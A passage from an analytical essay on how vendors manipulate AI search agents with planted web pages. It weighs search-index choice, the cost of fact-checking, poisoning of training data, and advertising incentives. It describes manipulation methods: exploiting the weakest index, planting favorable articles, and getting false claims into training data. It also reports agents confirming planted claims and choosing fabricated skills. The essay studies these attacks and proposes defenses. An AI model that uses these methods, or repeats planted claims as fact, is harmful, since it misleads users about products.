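| Claude (Anthropic) | Brave, according to the lawsuit |
| Meta AI | Google, Bing and SerpApi (2025) |

If Google demotes the antivirus vendor's site, the penalty also affects an assistant that copies Google's results, but not one that searches Brave. A spammer can therefore look for the index with the weakest spam defenses, since bought links that fail on Google may still work on Bing.

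An AI company that rents an index can block domains from the results it receives, but it can't search the whole web for link farms, as researchers did with AltaVista's index. It would have to look for patterns in the results of its own users' searches, such as several unknown sites that keep appearing together and recommending the same product.

Smaller indexes also omit more pages. The Knight-Georgetown Institute puts Google's index at more than 400 billion documents, while Brave's held about 40 billion pages in February 2026, according to Novaknown's *New York Times Sues Brave Over Selling Its Articles to AI Companies* (2026). Many of the missing pages are probably worthless, but they may include an honest page about an obscure product, and without it the vendor's page has less competition.

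Judge Mehta also ordered Google to give competitors a copy of its index, but only once. The copy could help an AI company recognize established sites, but it would soon be of little use against spam sites that last only a few weeks.

Using several indexes can also help a defender. An agent could give more weight to pages that rank well in two indexes run by different companies, so that a vendor would have to fool both. This resembles scoring pages from several trusted starting points and keeping the lowest score. But the agent would also exclude many honest pages, since Google and Bing often return different results for the same query.

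### One answer instead of ten results

A person who distrusts the first search result can try the second, but an agent's user may see only the agent's recommendation or the program it installed. McKaye argues that this is the real change, because the web was never trustworthy but searchers could at least see where a claim came from.

The change may make each success more valuable to the manipulator. In the invented antivirus market, the vendor with the top result earned $1,400 a month from 10,000 searches, with one visitor in a hundred buying. Suppose the same 10,000 people ask an agent instead. If it endorses the vendor in only one answer out of ten, and 5 percent of the users who see the endorsement buy, the vendor makes 50 sales and earns $2,000.

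The 5 percent is a guess, but an endorsement could well sell better than a link. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) cites a review of 121 randomized trials that found AI models were as good as people at changing attitudes and behavior. Most such trials test deliberate persuasion, so they don't show how many users follow a product recommendation.

Reading sources themselves never protected users very well. In the British shopping experiment, fake reviews misled the people who read them. An agent's answer can also include a warning that the user wouldn't have looked for, such as the stock-tipping service's regulatory penalty. Losing this safeguard matters more when an agent acts without asking the user, as it could after choosing one of the fabricated skills in SearchGEO.

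McKaye suggests that agents could return some of the judgment to the user by reporting disagreement, such as that three sources recommend one brand, two recommend another, and one is a forum thread the agent couldn't verify. He doubts that companies will do this, because people prefer a plain answer. Counting sources would also help a vendor who had written all three favorable ones, so the agent would need to say who seems to be behind each source.

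### Checking claims, and what it costs

Donath and Schneier observed that Google "cannot read" and relies on stand-ins for quality, such as links. A language model can read a vendor's page, find a claim of first place in a laboratory test, and look for the laboratory's own results. This ability, which PageRank lacked, is the clearest advantage that agents have over older search engines.

But each check an agent makes costs money. Brave charges $5 per 1,000 searches, or half a cent each, according to Novaknown. In SearchGEO, GPT-5.4-mini searched 1.4 times per question and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 4.9 times, which would cost 0.7 and 2.5 cents at Brave's price. A careful check of an antivirus recommendation might take 20 searches and cost 10 cents. Having the model read the pages would cost extra, possibly more than the searches. Companies with their own index may pay less per search.

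Ten cents is trivial to someone about to spend $40 on software, but it adds up for a free service. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that its advertising was earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, and that ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users (*A milestone in expanding access to AI*). That is less than a dollar a year per user, enough for fewer than four searches a week at Brave's price. Subscriptions and other income also pay for ChatGPT, but an operator would probably still save its most careful checks for purchases, health and other questions where a mistake would do more harm.

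Operators could also check a claim once and reuse the result for many users. A search engine calculates a page's PageRank once and uses it for every query, while an agent that checks claims from scratch repeats the work for each user. If the operator stored the finding that a laboratory test didn't exist, the agent could use that finding in its next thousand answers about that antivirus program.

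An agent that searches more doesn't necessarily check claims better, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's failures in SearchGEO showed. McKaye points out that comparing a finished report with its sources will confirm a planted claim, because the sources contain it.

Checks work best when someone other than the vendor controls the record. The vendor can't add itself to a real laboratory's list of results or remove a fine from a regulator's website. No such record exists for a claim that customers find the program easy to use, so the agent has to rely on reviews and forum comments that the vendor can fake. Reading should therefore help agents more when they check facts than when they judge opinions.

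### What the model already knows

A search engine starts with an index, while a language model also brings knowledge from its training. Mohanadasan (2026), in *ChatGPT Already Knows Who It'll Recommend Before It Searches*, read 60 conversations and found that ChatGPT wrote brand names into its search queries before it had fetched a page. This evidence doesn't fully support the title, since a model can search for a brand and then not recommend it. But a brand named in the query is more likely to appear in the results.

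The SearchGEO results suggest that prior knowledge of established brands helps a model resist invented ones, though less so in new markets. This knowledge may also help explain why Tang and colleagues found no relation between the number of placements a client bought and how often assistants named that client.

Training could also preserve a successful deception. When a search engine deletes a spam page from its index, the page stops influencing the results. But if a model has learned a false claim from many copies of that page, deleting them won't remove the claim from the model. Targeting training is slower and less certain than planting pages for an agent to find today, because vendors would have to keep the claim online until a developer collected new training data, and couldn't easily tell whether the model had learned it.

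### The operator's own interests

De Valk's forecast depends on operators being both willing and able to remove manipulation. In an appendix to their 1998 paper, Google's founders, Brin and Page, predicted that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers". Their own prototype's top result for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers, which a search engine selling phone advertisements would have had trouble justifying to its advertisers. They had also noticed that a major search engine didn't return an airline's home page for a search on the airline's name, for which the airline had bought an expensive advertisement.

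Brin and Page worried most about hidden bias, such as a small ranking boost for friendly companies. They also argued that the better a search engine is, the fewer advertisements people need to find what they want. Google nevertheless came to depend on advertising. It earned money from many of the ad-filled sites that Moore and colleagues studied, but its Panda update reduced those sites' traffic.

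AI companies now face the same conflict. OpenAI launched advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, and by October they were available in 89 countries and had been used by more than 100,000 advertisers (*ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*). Google needs more income from AI Mode, its conversational search. *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* (Southern, 2026) reports that search revenue growth slowed for a second quarter in a row, partly because AI Mode earns less.

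In late October, Google announced ads in AI Mode for ten more countries and began showing them after follow-up questions in the United States (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). A single answer can carry four ads (Schwartz, 2026, *Google AI Mode With Four Ads*). In December, *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app* (Adegbola, 2026) reported that Google also planned to use conversations in its Gemini assistant to recognize when people want to buy something.

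Google and OpenAI both separate advertisements from answers. Google labels them as sponsored. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), ChatGPT uses one system to write the reply and another to choose an advertisement to show below it. In the second system, a language model interprets the conversation and selects candidate advertisements, and an auction sets the placement and price. OpenAI says advertisements don't influence the answers.

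If that separation holds, an antivirus vendor can't buy an endorsement from OpenAI the way companies once bought top positions from OpenText, an early search engine. But OpenAI still decides how much to spend on checking unpaid recommendations. By Brin and Page's argument, it might earn more by leaving those recommendations a little worse, so that honest companies have to advertise to be noticed. In Gandhi and colleagues' model, Amazon has a similar conflict over fake reviews.

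Advertising also gives operators a reason to fight GEO. A vendor who can get into ChatGPT's answers by planting three articles has less need to buy an ad there, so each successful placement may cost OpenAI an ad sale. Users can also leave an assistant that keeps recommending bad products, if they notice. Which incentive is stronger probably depends on how easily users can recognize a bad recommendation. Users will soon discover that a recommended restaurant has closed, but they may never learn that a recommended antivirus program misses half of all viruses.

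Google planned to bring AI Mode advertisements to Britain, Brazil and Mexico by the end of 2026, and this gradual expansion gives researchers a chance to look for bias. They could ask the same shopping questions in those countries before and after the advertisements arrive, and in countries without advertisements for comparison. If the unpaid recommendations began to favor advertisers, or to include more manipulated sources, only where advertisements had arrived, that would be evidence that the separation between advertisements and recommendations had failed.
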